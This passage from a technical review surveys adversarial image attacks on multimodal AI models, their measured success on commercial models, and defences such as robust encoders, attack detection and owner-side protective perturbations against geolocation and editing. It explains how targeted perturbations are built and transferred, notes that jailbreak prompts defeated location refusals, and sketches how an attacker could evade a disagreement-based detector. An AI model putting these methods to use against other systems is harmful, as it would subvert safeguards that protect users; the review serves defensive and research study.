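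Li, Xu and colleagues compared MPCAttack with two earlier attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, and also gave the earlier attacks the same range of surrogates. These are targeted success rates, in per cent, on models that only output text:

| Attack, 16/255 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | GLM-4.1V-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 17.3 | 68.1 | 59.9 | 31.0 |
| M-Attack, more surrogates | 24.2 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 33.0 |
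| FOA-Attack | 20.0 | 72.3 | 63.8 | 38.3 |
| FOA-Attack, more surrogates | 32.7 | 84.3 | 72.9 | 42.4 |
| MPCAttack | 32.5 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 58.2 |

With the extra surrogates, FOA-Attack roughly equals MPCAttack on Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA, so the choice of surrogates matters more than the new loss on those two models. The loss does help on GLM-4.1V. The InternVL3-8B figure slightly overstates how well the attack transfers, because the surrogate InternVL3-1B has the same type of image encoder.

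Removing CLIP weakened MPCAttack more than removing either of the other kinds of surrogate, and replacing CLIP with SigLIP2 also weakened it. SigLIP2 might work better than CLIP against BAGEL, whose encoder started as SigLIP2, but Li, Xu and colleagues didn't test a UMM.

Random crops make the perturbation less dependent on how the surrogate model resizes the image and where its patch borders fall. At each step, the attacker cuts out a random part of the altered image, enlarges it and computes the gradient from the enlarged crop. The perturbation then has to work at many positions and scales.

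The results in *SGHA-Attack* suggest that random crops make an attack less effective when the surrogate closely resembles the victim, and much more effective when it doesn't. M-Attack relies on random crops, while MF-ii simply matches the surrogate's final features to those of a target picture. On LLaVA at 8/255, M-Attack succeeded for 11.1% of images and MF-ii for 61.0%. On GPT-4o at 16/255, M-Attack reached 47% and MF-ii 0%. However, the two attacks differ in other ways, and M-Attack had only 100 steps on LLaVA, compared with 300 on GPT-4o.

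Attackers can also match features at several layers of the surrogate. A ViT's early layers respond to edges and textures, and its later layers to objects and scenes. Two encoders may compute similar outputs from different intermediate features, so an image that matches the target only in the surrogate's last layer may not fool another model.

SGHA-Attack uses Stable Diffusion to generate several pictures from a target caption and keeps the five that best match the caption according to CLIP. It then changes the altered image so that its features move closer to those of all five pictures, both in the encoder's final layer and in three earlier ones (layers 7, 9 and 11 in a 12-layer CLIP encoder). In each layer, the attack matches both the class token and the average of the patch features. Because the patch features are averaged, the dog's patches don't have to line up with those of any particular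 object in the target pictures.

Wang and colleagues added the components one at a time, starting from an attack that matches only the caption in the final layer:

| What the attack matches | BLIP-2 (%) | LLaVA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Caption, final layer | 70.6 | 27.6 |
| + five pictures, final layer | 83.3 | 66.1 |
| + picture features in three earlier layers | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| + both | 95.7 | 96.2 |
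| + both, and caption features in earlier layers | 94.7 | 96.4 |

Matching earlier layers brings the largest gain, especially on LLaVA, and also matching the caption at those layers brings no reliable further gain. The gain on LLaVA may have little to do with transfer, because LLaVA describes images from patch features and the earlier-layer loss is the first in the table to include them.

### Closed commercial models

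Both teams tried their targeted attacks on commercial models. The designs are secret, so these results can't be assigned to a particular encoder or counted as evidence about UMMs. The tests concern only text output:

| Attack | Budget | Test images | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude-3.5 | Gemini-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGHA-Attack | 8/255 | 100 from ImageNet | 20% | – | 3% | 8% |
| SGHA-Attack | 16/255 | 100 from ImageNet | 79% | – | 26% | 67% |
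| MPCAttack | 16/255 | 1,000 from ImageNet | 78.4% | 88.0% | 8.2% | 78.9% |
| MPCAttack | 16/255 | 1,000 from Flickr30K | 23.2% | 24.8% | 15.5% | 12.9% |

The perturbation budget matters a great deal. Doubling it and tripling the number of steps raised SGHA-Attack's success on GPT-4o from 20% to 79%. This fits with Hoscilowicz and Janicki's results, in which much smaller changes failed on closed models. At 16/255, the perturbation may also be visible. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Claude-3.5 reported the target, a cat by a window, but called the picture a "stylized or glitchy digital rendering".

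Success rates from different papers are not directly comparable because the papers judge success differently. Li, Xu and colleagues had the commercial model describe both the altered image and the target picture, then had another model rate how similar the descriptions were, counting any rating above 0.5 as success. Their instructions defined a score between 0.5 and 0.7 as the same subject with details missing or a different perspective, so "a dog in a garden" could pass for "a Samoyed asleep beside a fence". Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge success against the target caption. Both groups tested M-Attack on GPT-4o at 16/255 with 300 steps, and got 47% and 57.6%. The rates are also imprecise when only 100 images are tested. For example, Claude-3.5's measured rate of 26% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 18% to 35%.

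MPCAttack's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 88.0% on ImageNet to 24.8% on Flickr30K. Li, Xu and colleagues note that each Flickr30K picture has five human-written captions, and one generated description may not cover everything in them. On ImageNet, they instead compared two descriptions by the same model, which tend to share a style and focus. ImageNet pictures also usually have one main object, which makes it easier for the descriptions to have "the same subject".

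Claude-3.5 was evidently much easier to push into an error than into a specific, chosen error. On ImageNet, it was by far the hardest model to steer towards a target, but the untargeted version of MPCAttack still changed its description for 66.7% of images. Even AnyAttack, which changed GPT-4o's description for only 13.4% of images, changed Claude-3.5's for 42.2%.

Li, Yang and colleagues tried MABA, an untargeted attack, on newer models. The caption score fell from 84.49 to 42.13 for GPT-5, from 81.29 to 43.99 for Claude-4.5 and from 84.95 to 39.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These averages don't show how many captions were completely wrong and how many were only vague. Developers have since replaced all the closed models in these three studies with newer ones, so none of the results covers a model current in late 2026.

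### From one task to another

A user may ask for a description of an altered photograph, put a question about it or request an edit. Li, Yang and colleagues used the same altered images for captions and for 5,162 questions from VQAv2. MABA's loss uses only a caption, so the questions test transfer to a task for which nobody optimised the images. Averaged over their open models, which only output text, the accuracy was:

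| Type of answer | Clean (%) | Altered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 82.74 | 68.73 |
| Number | 58.33 | 35.05 |
| Other | 67.07 | 37.60 |

Accuracy fell by about a sixth on yes-or-no questions and by 40% or more on the others. As with VEAttack, lucky guesses probably explain some of that difference. The three closed models' scores also fell less on questions than on captions. For example, GPT-5's accuracy on questions fell from 80.88% to 62.23%, while its caption score halved.

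MPCAttack shows a similar gap. Its untargeted version changed GPT-5's description for 99.2% of the ImageNet pictures, but made GPT-5 answer wrongly for 45.0% of the pictures in MME, a test of yes-or-no questions. Li, Xu and colleagues used only questions whose correct answer was "yes", so a model that tends to answer "no" when a picture is unclear would count as fooled. The two tests also use different pictures.

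These studies score each task separately and don't report how many images fooled a model on both. In *CrossVLAD*, a stricter benchmark from 2025, a single altered image must make a model mistake one object for another in several tasks at once. This requirement can sharply reduce the success rate. If an attack fooled a model 80% of the time on each of four tasks, and its successes were independent across tasks, it would fool the model on all four only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. If the same images fooled the model on every task, the rate would stay at 80%. The average for each task is 80% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

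*CrossVLAD* calls a vision-language model "unified" if it handles many vision-language tasks, which need not include generating images. A model that only captions photographs, answers questions about them and locates objects in them would qualify. Success across such tasks therefore doesn't show that the same altered image would also spoil an edit, particularly in a model like BAGEL, which uses a second encoder for editing.

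Tan and colleagues made one comparison on BAGEL that involves both text and editing. They used its thinking mode, in which BAGEL writes out its reasoning before it produces the picture. For the umbrella instruction, clean portraits edited in this mode had an identity score of 0.23 and an Und-Score of 98.69, while portraits altered with CCS scored 0.00 on both despite the reasoning. They scored only the finished pictures, so it's unknown whether the written reasoning was already wrong about the portrait or the edit failed only when BAGEL drew the picture.

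## Can the understanding branch be trained to resist?

An image altered to fool one model often fools another, so a developer can't rely on keeping a model's weights secret. Adversarial training makes the model itself harder to fool by generating such images during training and teaching the model to answer correctly despite them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues showed that this can help a unified model that reads images through a discrete tokenizer. For continuous encoders, such as those in Janus-Pro and BAGEL, the evidence below comes from LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which output only text.

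### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training is a minimax problem:

minimize over θ the average over (x, q, a) of: max over δ of −log p(a | x + δ, q; θ), with every pixel change at most ε.

Here θ denotes the weights that training may change. The inner maximum is an untargeted end-to-end attack. For the dog photograph, PGD searches for the perturbation that makes "A dog runs on a beach" least likely, and the training step then adjusts the weights to make that sentence more likely for the altered photograph. The worst perturbation may be different after the weights change, so PGD has to start again for the next step.

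PGD only approximates the maximum, so a model can resist the attack used in training and still fail against a stronger one. Ten PGD steps also make each update require roughly eleven times the usual computation, which is a good reason to leave the language model out of the calculation if possible.

LLaVA uses a pretrained encoder. Stage 1 trains the projection layer on captioned images, and stage 2, called instruction tuning, trains the projection layer and the language model on questions and instructions. Developers can apply adversarial training to the encoder before connecting it to the language model, during these stages, or both.

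### Retraining CLIP on its own

An early method called TeCoA retrains CLIP to match altered ImageNet pictures with the names of their classes. Those names cover only part of what a picture can show, so the training may distort features for other content. TeCoA also compares features by cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on their size. If training doubled every number in the dog photograph's features, TeCoA's loss would not change, but LLaVA's projection layer would receive inputs twice as large as those it was trained on.

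*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) proposed FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) to avoid both problems. FARE needs no labels or text. Its loss, which has the same form as the one Bhagwatkar and colleagues used for tokenizers, keeps an altered image's features close to those the original encoder computed for the clean image. The permitted alterations include no change at all, so a low loss also means that clean images keep nearly their original features. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into a finished LLaVA without retraining anything else.

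FARE ran PGD for ten steps per image and went through ImageNet twice. That took about 0.2% of the computation behind the original CLIP, which had gone through 400 million images 32 times. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B under strong end-to-end attacks. Captions have CIDEr scores, and questions have accuracy in per cent:

| Encoder (training budget) | COCO: clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | VQAv2: clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
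|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

FARE beats TeCoA most clearly on clean images. Under attack, FARE also does better on captions, but with the larger training budget, TeCoA does slightly better on questions. Even the better FARE encoder loses 60% of its caption score at 4/255, so "robust" here means only that the attack does less damage.

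Schlarmann and colleagues also claim that the new encoder makes stealthy targeted attacks on LLaVA impossible. They tested this at budgets up to 4/255, and only the encoder trained at 4/255 resisted fully. Sim-CLIP, another method from 2024, also retrains CLIP on altered images while keeping its features close to the originals.

### Starting from a more robust encoder

Malik, Naseer and Khan argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026) that staying close to CLIP's original features limits how robust an encoder can become. They built LLaVA-1.5-7B around encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially without that restriction.

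Training a LLaVA for every candidate encoder would be slow, so they screened the encoders first. They fitted a linear map from each encoder's features to CLIP's, then checked whether the mapped features could still match pictures with the right class names under a ten-step attack at 1/255. Encoders that had learned from huge numbers of image-text pairs from the web did well, while those trained only to classify ImageNet pictures did poorly.

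The main tests used 500 images per dataset and gave the attacker full access to the model. One attack, APGD, ran for 100 steps against a single reference caption or answer. The stronger Ensemble attack used several references, then attacked the images that had survived again with more precise arithmetic. The scores below average two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets:

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions: clean | APGD, 4/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 | Questions: clean | APGD, 4/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
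|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 49.4 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 13.1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 26.1 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 73.6 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 35.2 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the original CLIP encoder and was trained on altered images paired with text from the web. Using it in LLaVA lowers the caption score on clean images by about four points, but under the Ensemble attack the score is three times as high as with FARE. The attack still cuts the caption score by more than half and accuracy on questions by half. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, matched the original CLIP on captions for clean images and averaged 44.2 under the Ensemble attack.

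Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial pretraining has to use image-text pairs and that scale alone isn't enough, but their experiments don't separate the effect of text from the effect of scale. The ImageNet-only encoder in the table is smaller and learned from far fewer images, and they didn't test an encoder trained on web-scale images without text. FARE's retraining was also tiny by comparison, so its lower scores may be due as much to the amount of training as to the requirement that it stay close to CLIP.

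The comparison with AdvXL-G is more informative. That encoder had the same kind of pretraining, followed by adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet classes. Although it is larger, it did worse on both clean and altered images. The extra classification training probably removed some of what a language model needs.

They also ran targeted attacks for 10,000 steps, using 25 photographs and three target captions. FARE gave partial protection at 4/255, but at 8/255 the attacks on it mostly succeeded. The LLaVA models with AdvXLCLIP-L largely resisted the attacks at both budgets. The 75 combinations of photograph and caption are too few for exact success rates to mean much, but FARE's failure at 8/255 shows how much the earlier claim of safety depended on the budget.

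An attacker who doesn't know about the new encoder does much worse. Adversarial images made at 8/255 on a LLaVA with the original CLIP lowered the FARE version's COCO score only from 118 to 114. Images made on the FARE version lowered the original's score from 126 to 45. All these models used the same language model, so sharing one evidently does little to help attacks transfer.

### Why training the language model isn't enough

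Malik and colleagues also trained LLaVA itself on altered images, made with three PGD steps at 4/255. The encoder stayed frozen, and only the projection layer and the language model learned:

| Encoder | Stages with adversarial training | Captions: clean | Ensemble, 8/255 | Questions: clean | Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| Original CLIP | Stage 2 | 54.8 | 0.8 | 36.6 | 0.3 |
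| Original CLIP | Stages 1 and 2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.6 | 0.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | None | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Stage 2 | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Stages 1 and 2 | 89.3 | 42.0 | 48.8 | 30.7 |

With the original CLIP, the training nearly halved the clean caption score and brought no useful resistance. (The paper reports the attacked averages as zero, but the individual scores average slightly more.) Malik and colleagues suggest that such training disrupts the match between image features and language. This probably happens because PGD can push a fragile encoder's features almost anywhere. The language model then has to produce "A dog runs on a beach" from features that could equally belong to a toy dinosaur, so it learns to rely less on the features, which would hurt its answers about clean photographs too.

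Their conclusion that a robust encoder is a "strict prerequisite" is slightly too strong. The encoder was frozen in the runs with the original CLIP, but FARE made the same fragile encoder much more robust by retraining it. The results therefore support only the narrower claim that training the language model can't compensate for an encoder that remains fragile.

With AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial instruction tuning added 4.3 points on questions under the Ensemble attack but only 1.9 on captions, and adding stage 1 hardly helped. Training the encoder during instruction tuning lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Training with three-step PGD on a comparatively small dataset may have overwritten some of what the encoder had learned from far more data.

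### Costs on ordinary images

Robust encoders lose the most accuracy on tasks that depend on fine detail, such as reading text. On TextVQA, accuracy on clean images was 42.9% with the original CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 31.0% with FARE. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there, the mean F1 score (higher is better) was 86.4 with CLIP, 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L and 77.1 with FARE.

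Fog and reduced contrast are a bigger problem. Malik and colleagues measured how far the COCO caption score fell between the mildest and most severe versions of several everyday distortions. For fog, it fell by 14% with the original CLIP, 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84% with FARE. For reduced contrast, it fell by 31%, 95% and 94%. This contradicts their claim that AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE and Sim-CLIP on every distortion. The robust encoders coped better with JPEG compression, where the score fell by 3% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 11% with CLIP. Resistance to small, carefully chosen changes to each pixel evidently doesn't carry over to large changes that affect the whole picture.

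A defence that takes less compute is to leave the encoder unchanged and add random noise to every incoming image. Under attack, noise raised the average cosine similarity between the altered and clean images' features from 0.53 to 0.71 with the original CLIP, and LLaVA's scores rose from near zero to about those of the robust models. This worked even when the attacker optimised the perturbation over many noisy copies of the image. But Malik and colleagues say it fails against an attacker who has full access and adapts completely to the defence.

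### UniGame

Su and colleagues brought adversarial training to a unified model, Janus-Pro-7B, with a different purpose. UniGame uses the generation branch to produce pictures that the understanding branch finds difficult, then trains the understanding branch on them. The main parts work as follows:

1. The frozen SigLIP encoder and projection layer turn a training photograph into visual tokens.
2. A small network, the perturber, shifts the tokens by a limited amount.
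3. The generation branch decodes the shifted tokens into a new picture.
4. The understanding branch encodes that picture and tries to answer the original question. The perturber's weights then change to make the correct answer less likely.
5. From time to time, a filter picks out the hardest pictures, those with a loss above the 60th percentile. It discards any whose CLIP similarity to the text is below 0.6, because the picture may no longer show what the question asks about. A buffer holds up to 50 of the rest.
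6. The understanding branch trains on clean photographs and on pictures from the buffer.

If CE is the loss for the correct answer, the two sides of the game are

understanding branch: minimize CE(clean photographs) + 0.5 × CE(buffer),

perturber: maximize CE(decoded pictures) − λ‖δ‖².

Here δ is the shift in the tokens, not in the pixels, and the second term discourages large shifts. Training keeps the language model's original weights fixed and updates small sets of added weights, called LoRA adapters. The perturber needs a much higher learning rate than the adapters (250 times as high in the best run); otherwise, the understanding branch quickly overpowers it.

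Su and colleagues checked which parts matter by measuring accuracy on VQAv2:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5 |
| Random noise in the tokens | 78.5 |
| Adversarial shifts in the tokens | 78.9 |
| + limit on cosine distance | 79.6 |
| + buffer | 80.2 |
| Shifted tokens decoded into pictures | 81.5 |
| + limit on cosine distance | 82.2 |
| CLIP filter instead of that limit | 82.7 |
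| + buffer (full method) | 83.4 |

Decoding makes the largest difference. Without it, the best variant is 0.7 points above ordinary fine-tuning, while the full method is 3.9 points above. Su and colleagues argue that decoding keeps the hard examples realistic. The comparison has no run in which randomly shifted tokens are decoded into pictures, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the examples being adversarial. Some of it might come just from having more varied training images.

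All these scores are for ordinary photographs. On AdVQA, the test of misleading questions, Janus-Pro scored 34.2% before any further training, 36.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 40.4% after UniGame. The reported gain of 6.2 points is over the model before further training, and the gain over ordinary fine-tuning is 4.0 points. The second robustness test, NaturalBench, uses difficult but unaltered photographs.

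Neither test involves a pixel perturbation, and there is little reason to expect UniGame to stop one. UniGame's training leaves the encoder and projection layer unchanged, so an altered photograph produces the same shifted tokens as before. Only the language model could respond differently. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA's language model on pixel attacks behind a frozen, fragile encoder, it remained almost defenceless. UniGame's training is different enough that this result isn't conclusive. Running PGD on Janus-Pro before and after UniGame training would settle the question.

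### A robust encoder inside a unified model

None of these experiments measured how much a robust continuous encoder would worsen a UMM's edits or generated pictures. If Janus-Pro lost the same share of its accuracy on clean questions as LLaVA did, it would lose about 5% of that accuracy with an encoder like AdvXLCLIP-L and 11% with one like FARE. Janus-Pro uses a retrained SigLIP encoder, so a developer would first have to make a robust version of that encoder.

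The effect on image generation would also depend on how the robust encoder is made. With a FARE-style encoder, the language model can stay as it is, so images generated from text alone should not change. An encoder with its own feature space needs a language model trained on its features. In Janus-Pro, the same language model also generates images, so retraining it could make those images worse unless the training included image generation.

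In BAGEL, a robust ViT would probably degrade everyday edits only slightly, since they barely depend on the ViT tokens, but it could do more harm to edits that require reasoning. A robust ViT would also do little to protect edits from an attack like Tan and colleagues', which works mainly through the VAE.

Malik and colleagues' experiments suggest that a robust encoder doesn't reliably protect a model that also uses a fragile one. They gave LLaVA both AdvXL-G and the original CLIP. On COCO, under APGD at 4/255, LLaVA scored 93.2 with AdvXL-G alone, 12.4 with CLIP alone, and 18.1 with both. On clean images it did as well with both as with CLIP alone, so the language model had apparently come to depend on CLIP's features, and the attack could exploit that dependence. If a UMM uses VAE tokens when it writes text, as BAGEL may in long editing sessions, a fragile VAE could similarly undo the benefit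 of a robust ViT.

The VAE encoder would be harder to retrain without damage. Suppose two versions of the beach photograph differ by at most 8 brightness steps at every pixel, and only one has faint ripples in the sand. An encoder that fully resists attacks within a budget of 8/255 has to give both versions nearly the same features, and a decoder that receives the same features can't restore the ripples in one and leave them out of the other. This hardly matters for a description, but it does matter for an edit that should leave the rest of the photograph untouched.

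### Using disagreement to detect an attack

A model with two encoders might at least be able to detect an altered image. In Tan and colleagues' tests, attacks on either of BAGEL's encoders lowered CKA, so BAGEL could compute CKA for each incoming photograph and flag unusually low scores. Tan and colleagues did not evaluate this detection method.

Such a detector would not have the original photograph for comparison, so it would need a threshold that works across portraits, screenshots and landscapes, even though CKA may vary a good deal among clean images. If altered images are rare, even a fairly accurate detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is altered, and the detector catches 95% of altered images but also flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 images, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right.

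An attacker who knew about the detector could also add a loss term that keeps CKA high, the reverse of Tan and colleagues' conflict loss. The extra condition might weaken the attack or require a larger budget, but if both encodings shifted together, the detector would have no disagreement to detect.

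## Can people alter their own images to stop a model from reading them?

A protective perturbation is a small change that an owner makes to an image before release to hinder its use by AI models. Robust training protects a model's users from altered images, but it also weakens this protection for owners. Most of the methods below try to stop a model from editing or imitating a picture, while two try to stop it from reading location from one. Those two were tested on commercial models with undisclosed designs, so the results don't count as evidence about UMMs.

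### What an owner might want to hide

A man used selfies a Japanese idol had posted to work out where she lived, then assaulted her. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite the case in *Hiding in Plain Sight* and argue that AI models now make this kind of search easy. A model can use the architecture, plants and light in a photograph together to guess the location, and some models can also zoom in or search the web.

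The owner of a photograph may also worry that a model will name the person in it, or infer that person's health, religion or income from objects in the room. An illustrator may fear that a model will describe a drawing so well that someone can paste the description into an image generator and get an imitation. Protection against editing cannot prevent this once a model has read the drawing correctly, because the description is text and carries no perturbation.

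Providers can tell their models to refuse such requests, as OpenAI does for some questions about location. But Wang and colleagues found that carefully written jailbreak prompts raised the response rate to 100%. A provider's refusals also don't apply to open models that people run themselves. The owner of a photograph has no control over either kind of model and can change only the photograph.

### Hiding a photograph's location

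Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *GeoShield*, tried to hide a photograph's location while leaving the rest of its content readable. First, GPT-4o writes a description T of the photograph that leaves out place names, landmarks and other geographical clues. CLIP then encodes both the photograph, as f(x), and the description, as g(T). The difference

z = f(x) − g(T)

stands for the location. Suppose there are just two features, one for "street with cars" and one for "European architecture", and that f(x) = [3, 2] and g(T) = [3, 0]. Then z = [0, 2], which is the architecture alone. PGD makes the altered photograph's features less similar to z and more similar to g(T), so ideally they move from [3, 2] to [3, 0].

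GPT-4o also lists objects that could reveal the location, such as a TV tower, and an object detector finds them in the picture. The loss makes the altered photograph less similar to those regions too. GeoShield optimises the perturbation on random crops as well as on the whole picture, to keep it effective on large photographs.

The subtraction is crude, because z also contains anything else the description leaves out, such as the weather. The default version also reduces privacy, because the owner has to send the unprotected photograph to GPT-4o. An open model could do the same job on the owner's computer, though perhaps less well.

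Liu and colleagues used three CLIP encoders as surrogates, with 200 steps and a budget of 8/255. They tested the result on 1,602 Google Street View pictures from 88 countries. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each model placed within a certain distance of the true location:

| Model | 1 km: clean | Altered | 25 km: clean | Altered | 750 km: clean | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
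| GPT-4o | 7.3 | 1.1 | 17.7 | 2.9 | 73.4 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.1 | 1.4 | 23.2 | 3.6 | 78.0 | 20.9 |
| Claude-3.5 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 57.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 21.9 | 13.0 | 79.2 | 59.1 |

The protection worked well on three of the models, while random noise barely changed their accuracy. But Gemini-2.5 still placed most of the altered pictures within 750 km of their true location, which is roughly the right country. Gemini's result matters most here because an owner can't choose which model a stalker uses.

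Liu and colleagues also compared descriptions of the original and altered pictures. They conclude that GeoShield preserves the core content, but the evidence is weak. LLaVA-1.5's descriptions scored 0.25 with GeoShield on BLEU, which measures shared wording from 0 to 1. They scored 0.22 with M-Attack, which alters a picture so that models read it as more like an unrelated one, and 0.48 with AnyAttack, which hardly hid the location. Shared wording is also a poor measure of whether a description is correct.

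Wang and colleagues criticise methods like this one for changing pixels directly, because a perturbation strong enough to hide the location tends to be visible. Their method uses a diffusion model, which converts the photograph into a compact grid of numbers, adds noise to the grid and then removes the noise step by step. The method slightly changes the grid during these steps, so the finished photograph looks subtly redrawn. The surrogate is GeoCLIP, which learned to match photographs with GPS coordinates, as CLIP learned to match them with captions.

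On five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, this method reduced accuracy within 1 km to below 5% and moved the guesses more than 2,500 km from the true location. The second figure is presumably an average, so a few very large errors could account for most of it. If a model placed eight out of ten photographs correctly and the other two 13,000 km away, the average error would be 2,600 km. The models rarely guessed within 1 km, but they could still have identified the right country for most photographs.

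Wang and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the region or country often requires visible changes. An optional extension finds revealing objects and paints over them with something else. It reduced accuracy to 0% for the region and 20% for the country, but the owner has to post a photograph with different contents.

### What counts as success

Suppose someone alters a holiday photograph so that a model captions it "a patterned surface". A stalker then asks the model whether the picture shows a town or a coast, what language the sign is in and which side of the road the cars drive on. If the model answers "a coast", "Portuguese" and "the right", the stalker has learned a good deal about where the photograph was taken, even though the caption was wrong.

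A model can easily miscaption an altered image and still answer questions about it correctly, because attacks such as VEAttack usually damage captions more than answers. Some of the correct answers are probably guesses, so anyone testing the protection has to ask many questions about each private fact and compare the answers with those the model gives without the image.

One simple measure is the share of the leak that the perturbation removes:

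(accuracy on clean pictures − accuracy on altered pictures) / (accuracy on clean pictures − accuracy on blank pictures).

If a model identifies the correct country for 80% of clean photographs, 30% of altered ones and 10% when it gets a blank image, the perturbation removes (80 − 30) / (80 − 10), or about 71%, of the leak. Accuracy here should mean how often someone who has read all the answers can work out the fact. Scoring each answer separately can be misleading, because a model that always answered a yes-or-no question wrongly would score 0%, but anyone who noticed the pattern could learn the fact by reversing its answers.

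The test should also cover several photographs of the same person, since a stalker rarely has only one. If three of ten guesses agree on the same suburb and the rest are scattered across the world, that suburb is probably right. The location results are informative because they measure the private fact itself, but they are incomplete because a single guess at the coordinates doesn't show what someone could learn by asking more questions.

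Tan and colleagues claim that CCS, their protection against editing, can also prevent misuse of the understanding branch. But they didn't ask BAGEL follow-up questions about the person's age, clothes or surroundings. Their few examples show that BAGEL can misdescribe an altered picture, but it might still be able to extract private facts from one.

A determined person can also see that "toy dinosaur" is the wrong description for a portrait, realize that something has interfered with the model, and try another model or process the picture first. A plausible but wrong location would not alert them in this way. An owner who wants to mislead a person may therefore do better with a perturbation that doesn't affect how the model describes the obvious content, as GeoShield tries to do. An automated program that collects descriptions of millions of pictures might accept either error.

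### What survives processing

Portraits rarely stay exactly as their owners saved them. Photo-sharing sites shrink and recompress uploads, and people take screenshots. Tan and colleagues tested how well CCS stops BAGEL's edits after three common operations, using the instruction about a smile and a book. As before, lower scores for resemblance (identity) and for following the instruction (Und-Score) mean better protection:

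| Portrait given to BAGEL | Identity | Und-Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.48 | 100.00 |
| CCS, untouched | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CCS, then Gaussian blur | 0.00 | 11.75 |
| CCS, then resizing | 0.12 | 42.75 |
| CCS, then JPEG compression | 0.30 | 70.75 |

Tan and colleagues say that CCS remains effective under all three operations. This is accurate for blur but overstated for JPEG compression. After compression, BAGEL fulfilled about 70% of the instruction and recovered much of the resemblance. The compressed CCS portraits did no better than uncompressed portraits protected with Mist, an older method (0.19 and 64.25).

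The paper doesn't report how strong the operations were or give scores for clean portraits put through them. Blur can spoil an edit by itself, so some of the apparent protection after blurring may not come from CCS. The test covers only edits, so how well BAGEL would describe a CCS portrait after compression is unknown. CCS gives a low weight to the ViT loss, which targets the encoder BAGEL uses to describe images.

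The protection still worked in BAGEL's thinking mode, so written reasoning evidently can't supply information that the encoders didn't. Scoring that reasoning for private facts would be easy to add to the experiment.

A perturbation that fails to stop an edit might even help it. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, tested three protective methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5, which is an image generator rather than a UMM. Depending on the task and the automatic score used, 54% to 78% of protected pictures gave edits that matched the text prompt at least as well as edits of the clean picture.

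Random noise had a similar effect. Tang and colleagues explain that a diffusion model tends to replace noisy areas with new content, so a noisier starting picture gives the prompt more influence.

But a better match with the prompt isn't necessarily bad for the owner, because the scores compare the edit only with the text, not with the original photograph. For example, one prompt was for two cats on a couch, while the photograph showed a girl entering a cabin. If the perturbation made Stable Diffusion ignore the girl and draw better cats, the score would rise even though less of her remained. The lower percentages are also close to the 50% expected by chance.

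The effect didn't appear in Tan and colleagues' experiments on BAGEL. For the Eiffel Tower instruction, clean portraits had an Und-Score of 85.83, so the score could have risen, but all seven protective methods lowered it.

### Making the editor refuse

The methods described so far try to damage what a model extracts from a picture. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead targets the moderation classifier, a separate filter that checks pictures for forbidden content before an image editor works on them. If the filter misclassifies a holiday portrait as sexually explicit, the editor refuses every instruction to edit it.

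The filters are secret, so MIRAGE uses public image encoders and open moderation models as surrogates. For the encoders, it looks for the perturbation that solves

maximize Σᵢ average over y of cos(Fᵢ(x + δ), Fᵢ(y)), with every pixel change at most ε,

where Fᵢ is a surrogate encoder and y is one of five explicit pictures or three explicit texts. The owner doesn't paste any of this content into the portrait. PGD only moves the portrait's features closer to those of the explicit examples.

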